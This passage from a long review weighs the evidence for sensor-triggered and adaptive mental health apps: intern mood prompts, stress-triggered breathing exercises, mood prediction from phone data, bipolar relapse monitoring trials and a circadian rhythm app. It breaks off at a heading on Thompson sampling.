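However, some of the 0.017-point gain may not require continuous sensing. If half of the variance in weekly mood comes from lasting differences between interns, and the slope is the same for these differences as for changes within each intern, an app could gain about 0.010 points by asking interns about their usual mood once and prompting only those whose usual mood is lower. Weekly sensing would then add only 0.008 points. The calculation also treats the mood rating as the true state, and a system that inferred mood from phone sensors would lose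 part of the gain to errors.

### Later cohorts

The 2020 cohort received a more engaging kind of prompt. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that grouped 1,779 interns into teams and randomized the teams each week to compete on steps, on sleep or not at all. Competing on steps added 106 steps a day on average, about as many as the activity prompts of 2018. The estimated benefit fell from 185 steps in the first week to 26 in the twelfth, although the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Competing on sleep added about 10 minutes a night at first, but the effect fell by 1.9 minutes each week and averaged zero over the 12 weeks.

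The competitions did not noticeably improve mood. The estimated effect was +0.02 points with a standard error of 0.02, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average benefit above 0.06. This isn't surprising, since 106 steps is only about 1.4 percent of the interns' daily steps. The researchers ran the step competition again with the next cohort, according to Veeva's registry entry *Intern Health Study 2021*.

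Later trials returned to individual messages and randomized them daily. Veeva's *Intern Health Study 2022* lists 2,562 interns from the 2022 and 2023 cohorts and again includes the previous week's mood among the factors that might change the messages' effect. *Improving prediction in M-estimation by integrating external information from heterogeneous populations* (2025) used data from 1,253 interns in the 2023 cohort to try to improve estimates of how prompts affected the step counts of 859 interns in the 2024 cohort. The earlier data changed the estimates little, partly because the cohorts differed, so a rule learned from one year's interns may not suit the next.

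The researchers' main remedy for the harm after good weeks was to change the wording of the prompts. After the 2018 trial, NeCamp and colleagues planned to encourage people who were doing well to keep it up instead of telling them to improve. Tundra Space's *Intern Health Study 2024* lists 1,047 interns enrolled in the 2024 trial, in which the app drew from 358 sets of messages. Veeva's *Intern Health Study 2024* describes four versions in each set, for interns with low, moderate or high recent readings and for those with no data.

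Each day the app sent either a matched message or nothing, with equal probability. This design can show whether matched messages still lower mood after a good week. It can't show how much the matching contributes, because no intern was randomly assigned a mismatched version. If matching removes the harm, the app will have less reason to hold messages back, and the benefit of sensing mood will come from choosing the content of each message.

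For the 2025 cohort, the researchers gave software more control over the messages. Tundra Space's *Intern Health Study 2025* describes a trial with a planned enrollment of 1,000 interns, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the results of its earlier choices, selects the messages' content. According to the trial directory Syfrah, the options include different therapeutic techniques, such as distanced self-talk, and whether to mention the intern's own data.

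## Exercises triggered by bodily signs of stress

In the Intern Health Study, prompts helped most after a week of low mood, but a weekly average can't show which hour was bad. A wearable sensor can react within half an hour, without any input from the user. If timing matters much, a short exercise should calm people more when it follows a bodily sign of stress than when it comes at a random time. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues tested this at the University of Graz in two trials, one of slow breathing with 60 people and one of mindful breathing with 50. Most participants were students in their early twenties, and none reported a mental disorder.

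### From heartbeat to alarm

Participants wore a sensor that recorded their heartbeat and movement from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on four weekdays. For every minute, software calculated heart rate variability from the gaps between heartbeats:

RMSSD = √(average of (gap − previous gap)²)

This number drops when people move around, whether or not they are stressed. The researchers therefore used the first day for calibration and fitted a line for each person:

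predicted RMSSD = a + b × movement

On the other three days, the software marked a minute as low if variability was more than half a standard deviation below the prediction for that amount of movement. The phone gave an alarm when 13 of the last 28 minutes were low, and the sensor could not trigger another for an hour. Requiring 13 low minutes filters out brief dips, but it also delays the alarm until at least 13 minutes into an episode.

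The researchers chose 13 out of 28 because an earlier simulation had found this setting good at detecting periods of poor social contact, but it was erratic in daily life. Forty of the 60 people in the slow-breathing trial never got an alarm, compared with 6 of the 50 in the mindfulness trial. The average number of alarms over three days was 4 in the slow-breathing trial and 14 in the mindfulness trial. One possible reason is that a single day is too short for calibration, because the threshold no longer fits if someone is much more active later in the week.

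The phone also sent prompts at random times. After either kind of prompt, participants rated their stress and brooding, did a one-minute exercise and rated both again. In the slow-breathing trial, they inhaled for four seconds and exhaled for six. In the mindfulness trial, they paid attention to either their breath or a neutral object nearby, chosen at random.

### Calmer hearts, but no extra calm from the timing

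Stress fell 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the slow-breathing trial (0.15 SD) and 0.07 points in the mindfulness trial (0.08 SD). Brooding fell about 0.1 SD in both. The sensor made no detectable difference to either. In the slow-breathing trial, stress fell 0.02 points less after alarms than after random prompts (p = 0.82).

The small number of alarms weakens this evidence against sensing. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17 points either way. The trial could therefore have missed a further 0.15-point fall in stress from sensor timing, which would have more than doubled the average fall. Participants also had little room to improve, because their average stress ratings before the exercises were 2.23 and 1.91 on a scale that starts at 1.

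Unusually high stress ratings tend to fall on their own, so if the alarms had picked out stressful moments, stress should have fallen more after them even if the exercises were useless. It didn't, which suggests that the alarms often went off when people felt no more stressed than usual.

Timing did affect the heart measures. In the ten minutes after an exercise, heart rate variability rose about 13 percent more following alarms than following random prompts in the slow-breathing trial, and about 9 percent more in the mindfulness trial. Some of this difference is recovery that would have happened anyway, since the alarm goes off only when variability is low. To estimate how much, the researchers searched the recordings for episodes that met the alarm's rule but had not led to a prompt, for example because they fell in the silent hour after an alarm. Variability rose 7 to 8 percent more after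 real alarms than after these episodes. But which episodes led to a prompt was not random, and those in the silent hour may have been parts of longer spells of low variability that were slower to end.

Slow breathing also changes the heart's rhythm directly, so a better reading doesn't necessarily mean a better mood. In *Developing just in time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to counter stress*, Schwerdtfeger calls physiological triggers premature for use in daily life, because algorithms that work well in simulations are hard to run in real time.

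### How much the exercises contribute

Every prompt in the Graz trials came with an exercise, so some of the fall in stress may come from answering the same questions twice, wanting to please the researchers or taking a break. Looking at a neutral object lowered stress about as much as mindful breathing, and Schwerdtfeger and colleagues suspect that distraction explains both.

Asking people about their stress repeatedly may not lower it on its own. In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024), stress rose by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale between two ratings during a control phase. In a later phase, when people received randomly chosen exercises, it fell by 0.39 points. The phases were at different times, so other changes could explain part of the difference.

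Stress may fall more in people who are more stressed. In *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) recruited eight adults who often felt stressed and recommended exercises of four to nine minutes when they reported stress of at least 40 out of 100. Average stress dropped from 48.0 to 42.1 (0.27 SD) right after an exercise. This too is a before-and-after comparison, and some of those high ratings would have fallen without an exercise.

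In *Proximal Effects of a Transdiagnostic, Ecological Momentary Intervention for Enhancing Resilience*, Gugel, Rauschenberg and colleagues (2026) studied their app, which offered 37 young people with early mental health problems a breathing or self-compassion exercise whenever they reported high stress or low mood. At the next survey, negative mood was 0.12 SD lower and stress 0.14 SD lower if they had done the exercise than if they hadn't, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. The participants chose whether to do the exercise, and they may have been more willing when their situation was already improving.

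The ALERT trial avoids this problem by choosing at random when to give an exercise. In *Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)*, 72 people at increased risk of mental disorders answered four surveys a day for 16 days. Each day the software picked two of the surveys at random and followed each with an exercise. Everyone rated their mood again half an hour after every survey, so the surveys without an exercise show how mood changes without one.

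| Exercise | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Improved | Improved |
| Savoring pleasant experiences | Improved | Improved |
| Accepting one's feelings | Improved | Improved only when it was high |
| Rethinking negative thoughts | No improvement | No improvement |

These results are better evidence than the Graz trials that short exercises can improve mood, at least for half an hour. They offer only modest support for sensing how the user feels first. Gratitude and savoring exercises helped on average when sent at semi-random times, so an app could send them without that information. Only the acceptance exercise gives a reason to sense distress, and even that exercise improved positive mood in general.

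Depression, anxiety and wellbeing also improved over the 16 days. But everyone did the exercises, so these improvements have the same weakness as the before-and-after figures in the pooled trials. They also can't show whether the momentary improvements caused the lasting ones.

### Other attempts to trigger support by sensor

In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) planned to compare messages with no messages in both good and bad moods. For two weeks, 38 people who were quitting smoking wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors. An algorithm used their breathing and heartbeat to look for high negative mood, and the software then randomly sent or withheld a short mindfulness exercise or motivational message.

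The algorithm was too strict. Participants completed only six surveys after it detected high negative mood, too few to analyze. That left only moments the sensors had classified as calm or smoke-free, and because of the faults, the researchers could not be sure those classifications were correct.

Among the 16 people who wore the sensors and did the exercises regularly, negative mood in the final week averaged 1.98 out of 5 after a message and 2.07 without one. The messages had no significant effect before they quit or over the full ten days after quitting. The final-week result was the only significant one among 27 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about 32 percent of the time, even at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.014.

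*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar plan for 75 smokers. In both stressed and unstressed minutes, the software would decide at random whether to prompt a stress exercise, then track stress and smoking for two hours. This would directly measure how much more an exercise helps at a stressful moment than at an unstressed one, but the main results do not seem to have been published.

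The largest study to combine a wristband with surveys is DynaM-INT, which enrolled 215 students with raised distress in five cities. Ten times a day, its software calculated a stress score by averaging each student's mood ratings with heart rate and skin conductance, corrected for movement (Bögemann, Krause and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*). It offered an exercise when the score was higher than in 60 percent of the surveys from a calibration week. Depending on their group, students either found three more positive ways to see a bad event or imagined something pleasant happening later that day.

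The sensors added little convenience, because the software needed a completed survey before it could act. Students answered only 43 percent of the surveys and completed 43 percent of the exercises that the software triggered. If, as the threshold assumes, 40 percent of the 60 weekly survey times were stressful, students had 24 stressful moments a week and completed about four triggered exercises, or one for every six moments. When asked whether the app had helped them use their skills in stressful periods, they gave average ratings of just under 4 out of 7.

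Bögemann and colleagues assess whether the system works technically and leave its effect on stress to a later analysis. That analysis can't isolate the value of timing, since both groups receive exercises at stressful moments. In the study plan, *Investigating two mobile just-in-time adaptive interventions to foster psychological resilience* (2023), Bögemann, Riepenhausen and colleagues propose a comparison with people from a separate observational study, but acknowledge that these people are not a formal control group.

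*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* (Johnson, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a proper control group. The researchers had enrolled 213 adults by June 2023 but had not begun the analysis when they published their plan in January 2025. Phones offer one group a brief exercise whenever its members report a stronger stress response than is normal for them. The other group tracks its stress and has access to the same educational material, but gets no such exercises. The comparison will therefore measure the combined effect of the exercises and their timing.

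### Do small effects add up?

An exercise that improves mood by 0.15 SD could matter more if people repeat it before the previous benefit has gone. Suppose that a fraction p of today's deviation from a person's usual mood remains tomorrow, and that one exercise a day adds a push u:

deviation tomorrow = p × deviation today + u

The deviation grows until the amount that fades each day equals the new push, and then it levels off at u/(1 − p). With u = 0.15 SD, that level is 0.21 SD if p is 0.3 and 0.30 SD if p is 0.5.

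This is the level just after each exercise. If the benefit fades steadily until the next one, the daily average is lower, at u/ln(1/p). It also depends on how many exercises people complete.

| Assumption | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a daily exercise worth 0.15 SD | 0.21 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Average over the day, same exercise | 0.12 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Average over the day, daily exercise worth 0.08 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.12 SD |
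| Average over the day, three exercises worth 0.15 SD each | 0.37 SD | 0.65 SD |

The last row shows what a loop might achieve if people completed every exercise it triggered and each exercise kept its full effect. DynaM-INT was designed to trigger three exercises a day, but its students completed about one a day, even counting those they started themselves.

An average shift of 0.12 to 0.22 SD is close to the effects in the pooled trials of partly adaptive apps, which were 0.15 for all outcomes and 0.21 for symptoms. But symptom questionnaires cover days or weeks, so momentary ups and downs partly cancel out and the SD is smaller than for single ratings. In DynaM-INT, a weekly average of negative mood would have an SD about a quarter smaller, so the same shift would be 0.17 to 0.29 SD. That is still fairly close to the pooled effects, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the 0.15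 SD push behind the estimated shift comes from a comparison without a control condition.

Under this model, the benefit builds up and fades within days. With p = 0.5, it reaches 97 percent of its full size after five daily exercises. When the person stops, a benefit of 0.30 SD falls below 0.01 SD within five days. Small momentary effects can therefore keep someone's mood slightly higher while the exercises continue, but they can't explain a benefit that remains months later. A lasting benefit would require some other change, such as the person learning a skill they keep using or solving a problem.

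### Carry-over and habituation

None of these trials followed the effect of a single exercise into the next day, so p has to be estimated from ordinary mood swings. Figures from Bögemann and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Lasting differences between people accounted for 42 percent of the variance in negative mood, differences between one person's weeks for 13 percent, and changes within a week for 45 percent. Two ratings from the same week, each measured relative to the person's usual level, therefore have an average correlation of about 0.13/(0.13 + 0.45) = 0.22.

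If this correlation arises only because moods fade at a constant rate, about 26 percent of a deviation remains after one day. If half of the variation within weeks is rating error, about 49 percent remains. These estimates fit the range of 0.3 to 0.5 used above, but they probably overstate how long the effect of an exercise lasts. A bad mood often persists because its cause does, as in a week of exams, whereas a breathing exercise ends after a minute. If only 10 percent of its effect carried over to the next day, a daily exercise that improved mood by 0.15 SD at first would raise average mood by only 0.07 SD.

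Gugel and colleagues tested whether mood was better after people had completed more exercises in total. The estimated effects were very small, with intervals that include zero. This doesn't rule out the kind of cumulative benefit calculated here, which would level off after a few days even as the total number of exercises kept rising.

Habituation would reduce the benefit, because the effects carry over so briefly that average mood depends almost entirely on the last few exercises. If the exercises lose half their effect by the second month, the improvement in average daily mood also halves. For a ten-day smoking study, *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) assumes that mindfulness reminders have no effect at first, work best on day five as people gain practice, and then weaken as people get used to them. The final-week result of Vinci and colleagues is weak evidence that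 practice helps, but their trial was too short to show whether a decline would follow.

The decline in use is better documented. Students in DynaM-INT had three weeks of triggered exercises, about a month apart, and the number they completed fell from 8.5 in the first week to 5.8 in the third. Even if each exercise still worked as well, that would reduce the average benefit by 31 percent. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* cites a meta-analysis of 70 trials in which only 34 percent of app users completed the full program.

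## Predicting mood from phone data, and the bipolar relapse trials

A loop that responds to low mood first has to detect it. The alarms in the Graz trials often went off when people felt no more stressed than usual, but they relied only on heartbeats and movement. A phone also records where its user goes, how often they unlock the screen and how long they talk. If software could infer mood from such data, it could keep working on days when the user doesn't feel like answering questions, which may be the most important days to monitor.

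### How well a phone can read one person's mood

In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could infer mood better than conventional statistical models. They used data from 50 cancer survivors who had answered several surveys a day for five weeks, 4,112 in all. For each survey, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) worked as an agent with eight software tools. It could, for example, compare the day's walking with the person's usual amount or look up similar past days. It usually made 6 to 12 queries, then predicted whether the person's positive and negative moods were high for that person.

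The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of high-mood moments that the software labels correctly and the share of other moments that it labels correctly. A program that always guesses that people are at their usual level scores 0.50.

| Information used | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guessing the usual level) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor data, conventional models | 0.52–0.53 | 0.50–0.51 |
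| Prepared summary without the current diary, one language model call | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Agent without the current diary | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sensor data and current diary, small text model | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Agent with the current diary | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Conventional models that used only sensor data, trained on 349 other participants, barely beat the constant guess. The agent did better than these models even without the current diary entry, but it could also look up the person's earlier survey answers and those of people with similar data. Adding a short diary entry about what was affecting the person's feelings raised its score to 0.72. Most of this accuracy probably comes from the diary, since a much smaller text model given the same kind of input scored within 0.04 of the agent.

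Some of the agent's success also comes from using each person's history. One participant's diary mentioned a close friend's funeral that day and worry about a parent's health. The participant had used the phone's screen for only 2 minutes, compared with a typical 14 minutes an hour, and people with similar diary entries had often wanted help with their feelings. But this participant had rarely both wanted help and been available for it, so the agent correctly predicted that they didn't want help this time.

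Pooled scores can therefore overstate how well software follows changes within one person. When scored separately for each participant, the agent with the diary averaged 0.68 for positive mood and 0.70 for negative mood, slightly below its pooled scores. The gap was larger for predicting whether people were available for support, where the pooled score was 0.72 and the average within a person was 0.60. This is probably because some people are nearly always available and others rarely are.

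The agent's numerical mood scores were worse than its yes-or-no labels. Its estimates of positive mood missed the reported score by 5.4 points on average, and the reported scores had an SD of 8.1. If 42 percent of the variance came from lasting differences between people, as it did for negative mood in DynaM-INT, always guessing each person's own average would miss by about 4.9 points (0.8 × 8.1 × √0.58, assuming a bell curve).

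*Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* (Alsalloum, Dalibalta and Hadijat, 2025) reviews 29 publications on personalized digital care and reports that personalized models improved mood forecasts by up to 25 percent. These models combined sensor data with momentary surveys, so the improvement isn't evidence for passive sensing alone. Most of the reviewed studies were small, and few tested their results on outside data.

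Personalization can also improve a forecast simply because the software learns a person's usual mood. With the variance shares from DynaM-INT, a program that always predicted each person's average would correlate at 0.65 (√0.42) with their actual ratings. That would look impressive in a pooled analysis, but the program would never detect a bad day. A forecast is useful to a loop only if it beats this program.

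### Leaked data and unfamiliar people

Beating the person's average is harder in real use than in a completed dataset, because nobody knows the average yet. Researchers often measure each day against a person's mean for the whole study, which accidentally uses data from later days to make the prediction. This is called temporal data leakage. For example, if someone is well for nine months and then depressed for three, a prediction in month two that uses the mean for the whole year already includes information about the later depression.

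In *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues analyzed a year of phone data from 29 patients with bipolar disorder, whom a psychologist interviewed every two weeks. The patients had 30 depressive episodes and 20 episodes of mania or hypomania, its milder form. The researchers looked for signs, such as larger swings in sleep or activity, that a patient was recovering more slowly from disturbances.

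Their models had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.85 and 0.88. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random day shortly before an episode than to a random day when the patient was well, so guessing would score 0.50. But the models included each patient's baseline risk, estimated from the whole year. The researchers acknowledge that the models are therefore "not truly predictive".

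Much of the apparent accuracy could come from knowing in advance who would relapse. Only 16 of the 29 patients had a depressive episode that year. Suppose a model ignored the phone data and gave those 16 a high risk score every day. Every day before a depressive episode would have a high score, but so would about 55 percent of well days (16/29). Counting ties as half, the AUC would be 1 − 0.55/2 = 0.72. For mania, which affected 11 patients, it would be 0.81.

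Even with this advantage, no model met the researchers' standard for clinical use: catching at least half of the episodes while labeling at least 95 percent of well days correctly. That standard is fairly lenient. The researchers estimate that it would allow about one false alarm per patient each month, or up to 350 a year among 29 patients. A system that caught half of the 50 episodes would raise up to 14 false alarms for each episode it caught.

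One way to avoid leakage is to use methods from factory quality control, which compare each new measurement with a person's own baseline. Ebner-Priemer (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, applies such a method to location data from 28 patients in the same study. It updates a running average every day:

new average = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × old average

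An alarm goes off when the average leaves the person's normal range. A small λ filters out odd days but delays the alarm. None of the measures, which included how many different places people visited and how long they stayed, reached both 70 percent sensitivity (the share of episodes or pre-episode periods detected) and 70 percent specificity (the share of well periods that raised no alarm). An earlier analysis of the same patients found that their own mood reports identified current episodes better than passive sensing did, although the weeks before an episode remained hard to recognize.

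Models also tend to fail on people they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues cite GLOBEM, a comparison of 18 algorithms on four sets of phone data, in which many algorithms detected depression little better than chance when applied to a different dataset. They also cite work in which mood models transferred poorly between countries but did much better after being personalized to the new country. Differences between cohorts of interns suggest that a change of year alone may make models less accurate.

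### What sensor errors cost

An inaccurate sensor reduces the gain from adapting in two ways: the loop misses some good moments to act, and it acts at some bad ones. Suppose a sensor's readings have a correlation of r with the true state. If a reading is one SD above its average, the best estimate of the state is only r SDs above its average. The predicted effects of an action then vary less than the true effects, with an SD of rσ instead of σ. The gain formula from the Intern Health Study still works after this one substitution:

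gain = μΦ(μ/(rσ)) + rσφ(μ/(rσ))

For the interns, μ was −0.029 and σ was 0.074. If r is 0.3, the SD of the predicted effects is 0.022, and the gain falls from 0.017 to 0.001 points of mood.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of r for current technology. If mood and its estimate both follow bell curves and the cutoff between "high" and "not high" is in the middle, then accuracy = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π. A balanced accuracy of 0.59 corresponds to an r of about 0.29.

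| How the loop learns about mood | Approximate r | Gain from adapting for the interns |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own rating | 1 | 0.017 points |
| Agent with the current diary | 0.63 | 0.008 points |
| Agent without the current diary | 0.29 | 0.001 points |
| Conventional sensor models | 0 to 0.08 | 0.000 points |

The gain falls faster than r because prompts did slight harm on average. The loop should send one only when it has good evidence that a prompt would help that week, and a weak sensor rarely provides that evidence. The best rule sends prompts in 35 percent of weeks with a perfect reading, but in only 10 percent with an r of 0.3. If prompts had no effect on average, the gain would shrink only in proportion to r, from 0.030 to 0.009 points.

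These estimates may be too pessimistic for the interns, because some errors cancel out over a week, which should make a weekly average easier to infer than mood at one moment. A loop could also act only on its most confident predictions. When the agent with the diary predicted whether people wanted to change how they felt, its balanced accuracy was 92 percent in the 348 surveys where it reported the most confidence. But those were only 8 percent of all surveys, and some may have come from people whose answers hardly varied, for whom sensing adds little.

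### Monitoring trials in bipolar disorder

Passive sensing looked most promising for bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of depression and mania separated by healthier periods. During mania, people typically sleep less, move more and talk more, and a phone can partly record all three. Both kinds of episode are also much larger changes than ordinary mood swings, so detecting them a few days early could be valuable even if day-to-day mood remained hard to infer.

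The longest series of trials comes from Copenhagen, where researchers developed a system called MONARCA, later called Monsenso. Patients rate their mood, sleep, activity and medication every day, the phone collects sensor data, and clinicians can respond to what they see. The first trial, MONARCA I, gave 78 patients either a phone with this system or an ordinary smartphone for six months, according to *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability*.

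The main analysis found no overall effect. But *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients who used the system had more sustained depressive symptoms and fewer manic symptoms than the control group. These findings are weaker evidence than the main result because they came from secondary analyses, according to *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*. Rating a low mood every day may encourage people to brood on it, which could explain the depressive symptoms.

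The next trial, MONARCA II, gave some support to this concern. Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues randomly assigned 129 patients to a new version of the system or to standard treatment for nine months (*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*, 2019). Average symptoms did not differ significantly, but patients with the system had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. They also reported less stress and a better quality of life. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

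The RADMIS trials tested whether smartphone-based monitoring could keep people with depression or bipolar disorder from being readmitted to psychiatric hospitals. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues (2023) consider both MONARCA trials and RADMIS together. They conclude that the system improved quality of life, lowered stress and increased the use of lithium, a mood stabilizer, but did not affect depressive or manic symptoms. They also cite an international task force's meta-analysis of smartphone programs, which found no evidence that the programs affected the severity of either kind of symptom.

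Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues then tested the response to the data more directly in the SmartBipolar trial, reported in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*. They randomly assigned 201 patients to one of three groups for six months. One group used the full system, with daily monitoring, CBT exercises and feedback from clinicians. Another used the same system without the feedback, and the third only rated their mood. The main outcome was mood instability, meaning how much a patient's mood ratings varied.

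| Trial | Patients | Length | Comparison | Main result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | Ordinary smartphone | No overall effect on symptoms |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | Standard treatment | Depressive symptoms +0.61 points (−0.77 to 2.00), manic symptoms −0.25 points (−1.1 to 0.59) |
| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | Same system without feedback, or mood ratings only | Difference in mood instability 0 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

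SmartBipolar provides no evidence that having a clinician act on patients' phone data helps. All its patients were already receiving specialized treatment, which may have left less for an app to improve. The trial also can't show whether monitoring prolongs depression, because all three groups rated their mood every day.

A German trial, BipoLife A3, came closer to an automatic warning system. Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*, planned to test whether automated feedback about early warning signs would keep patients well longer and out of the hospital. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Smartphone-Based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs* describes a multicenter trial with a 78-week program. The feedback goes through a physician, and the people assessing the patients don't know which group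 each patient is in. The results do not seem to have appeared in a separate paper.

### Why good predictions have not prevented relapses

*Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, published by Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert in November 2026, says that observational studies report over 95 percent accuracy in predicting new episodes of bipolar disorder, but that every randomized trial that used phone data to predict and prevent episodes has failed. Ebner-Priemer helped plan BipoLife A3, so the statement about failed trials presumably covers that trial too.

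High accuracy means little when episodes are rare. In the data that Ludwig and colleagues used, only about 350 of some 10,600 patient days fell in the week before one of the 50 episodes, so a program that never gave a warning would be right on about 97 percent of days.

The three researchers give leakage as one reason for the contrast. Another is that phones produce so many measurements that some will match relapses by chance. One standard set has 6,552 voice features. Even if none were related to relapse, about 330 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

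Studies often record the timing of episodes too vaguely for a model to learn from. A monthly interview that covers the past two weeks leaves half the days unclassified, and a monthly symptom scale that covers four days leaves about 85 percent of them unclassified. RADAR-MDD, a study of 600 people with depression, measured symptoms only every three months and detected too few new episodes to predict when they would start. The three researchers recommend studies in which every week can be classified as either ill or well.

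They also argue that developers choose signals because they are easy to collect. The number of unanswered calls, for example, is only loosely related to mania, whereas words spoken per minute would more directly measure rapid speech, a symptom of mania. The location measures in the 2026 bipolar study were an attempt to use signals closer to symptoms, but their predictions also fell short.

Many studies are also too short for enough relapses to occur. The three researchers put each patient's chance of an episode during MONARCA I or II at under 20 percent, and recommend trials in which it is at least 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment that halves the risk of relapse, a trial needs about 400 people if 20 percent of untreated patients relapse, and about 110 if 50 percent do.

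The small number of relapses is a weaker explanation for the failure to reduce symptoms, because researchers could measure symptoms in every patient. The confidence interval in MONARCA II rules out an average reduction in depressive symptoms of more than about 0.8 points.

Their remaining reason is that apps are burdensome and people stop using them. That is often true, but patients completed 87 to 95 percent of their self-assessments in the MONARCA system. Inaccurate sensors can't fully explain the Danish results either, because clinicians had patients' own daily ratings, which are more informative than sensor data. The weak part of the loop may have been the clinicians' response. A clinician who sees a falling mood score can call or adjust medication, but standard care already includes some of that, and treating an episode a few days earlier may not prevent it.

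### The circadian rhythm app

An app that tries to stabilize the body's daily clock has had much better results. Yeom, Jeong and colleagues published a year-long randomized trial of it in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in June 2026. The critique came out five months later and doesn't mention the trial. They enrolled 93 adults with major depression or bipolar disorder at five South Korean hospitals. All had been stable for at least two months but had experienced an episode in the past two years.

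The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?* describes the app, Circadian Rhythm for Mood. A Fitbit records sleep, activity and heart rate, and the phone measures light. The app uses these data to calculate how stable the user's daily rhythm is, forecast mood for the next three days, and recommend when to get bright light. It also sends an alert if the rhythm becomes less stable. The control group got a sham app that looked identical but always recommended bright light three hours after waking and gave no other useful feedback. Both groups continued their usual treatment.

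There was already some reason to expect a benefit. In *Association between circadian activity rhythms and mood episode relapse in bipolar disorder*, patients with a stronger daily rhythm had fewer relapses over the following year. MIMS's *Changes in sleep, activity patterns hint at depression relapse* describes a study of people with depression that similarly linked regular sleep to fewer relapses. But sleep may become irregular because an episode is starting, in which case stabilizing it might do little. Cho, Lee and colleagues had already studied the app in *Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker* (2020), but without random assignment.

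The new trial found a large effect. The 38 people analyzed in the app group had 15 episodes during the year, an average of 0.4 each, while the 42 in the sham group had 53, an average of 1.3 each. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and history, the sham group's rate was 3.39 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 6.17), which means the app reduced the rate by about 70 percent (interval 46 to 84 percent). The sham group also spent 2.8 times as many days in an episode.

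The evidence is strongest for depression, which accounted for 48 of the 68 episodes. There were 16 hypomanic episodes, too few for a precise estimate. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes* reports only four manic episodes, two in each group. It also reports that people with the sham app were 3.4 times as likely to have a recurrence, but that figure compares numbers of episodes, and one person could have several.

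Dropout could have exaggerated the result, since nine people left the app group before providing any follow-up data, compared with four in the sham group. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that the nine had relapsed as often as the sham group and that the four had not relapsed at all. The ratio fell to 1.75 (1.07 to 2.88), which still means 43 percent fewer episodes with the app. For dropout to explain the whole difference in the raw counts, the nine would have to have had more than four episodes each.

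There are other reasons for caution. The Mental Elf notes that the psychiatrists treating the patients were also the investigators at each site, and that the senior author co-founded the company behind the app. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Efficacy of the Mobile Application for Prediction and Prevention of Mood Episode* lists that company, Hucircadian, as the sponsor. The researchers couldn't reliably track changes in medication during the year, according to Psychiatric News. Some users of the sham app may have guessed which version they had, because its advice about light never changed. Small trials with striking results often overestimate the true effect, so independent researchers need to repeat this one.

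The trial nevertheless weakens the claim that all such attempts have failed. It follows some of the critique's advice: it lasted a year, its patients relapsed often enough to measure a difference, and psychiatrists assessed episodes in person. The sham group's rate of 1.3 episodes a year doesn't seem implausibly high, since patients in the study by Ludwig and colleagues averaged 1.7.

The app's success, if it holds up, may come from regulating sleep timing, which influences mood, rather than from predicting mood accurately. The app gives advice about light every day, whether or not its forecast is accurate, and a wristband can measure sleep timing much more directly than mood.

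The trial can't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting. The researchers chose the sham app's advice to have little effect, so it wasn't the best advice an app could give without sensors. Advice to get bright light soon after waking every day might prevent some of the same episodes. A third group given that advice would show what the sensors add.

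## Algorithms that learn what works for one user

Most of the apps described so far followed rules their designers set in advance, such as offering an exercise when stress is high. With reinforcement learning, software learns the rule from the results of its own actions. It takes an action, records a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Companies also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on users' ratings, but health apps use a much simpler version that can run separately for each user. If people respond very differently to the same support, such an algorithm could have a much larger effect on some of them than the small average effects in these trials.

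### Thompson sampling step by step

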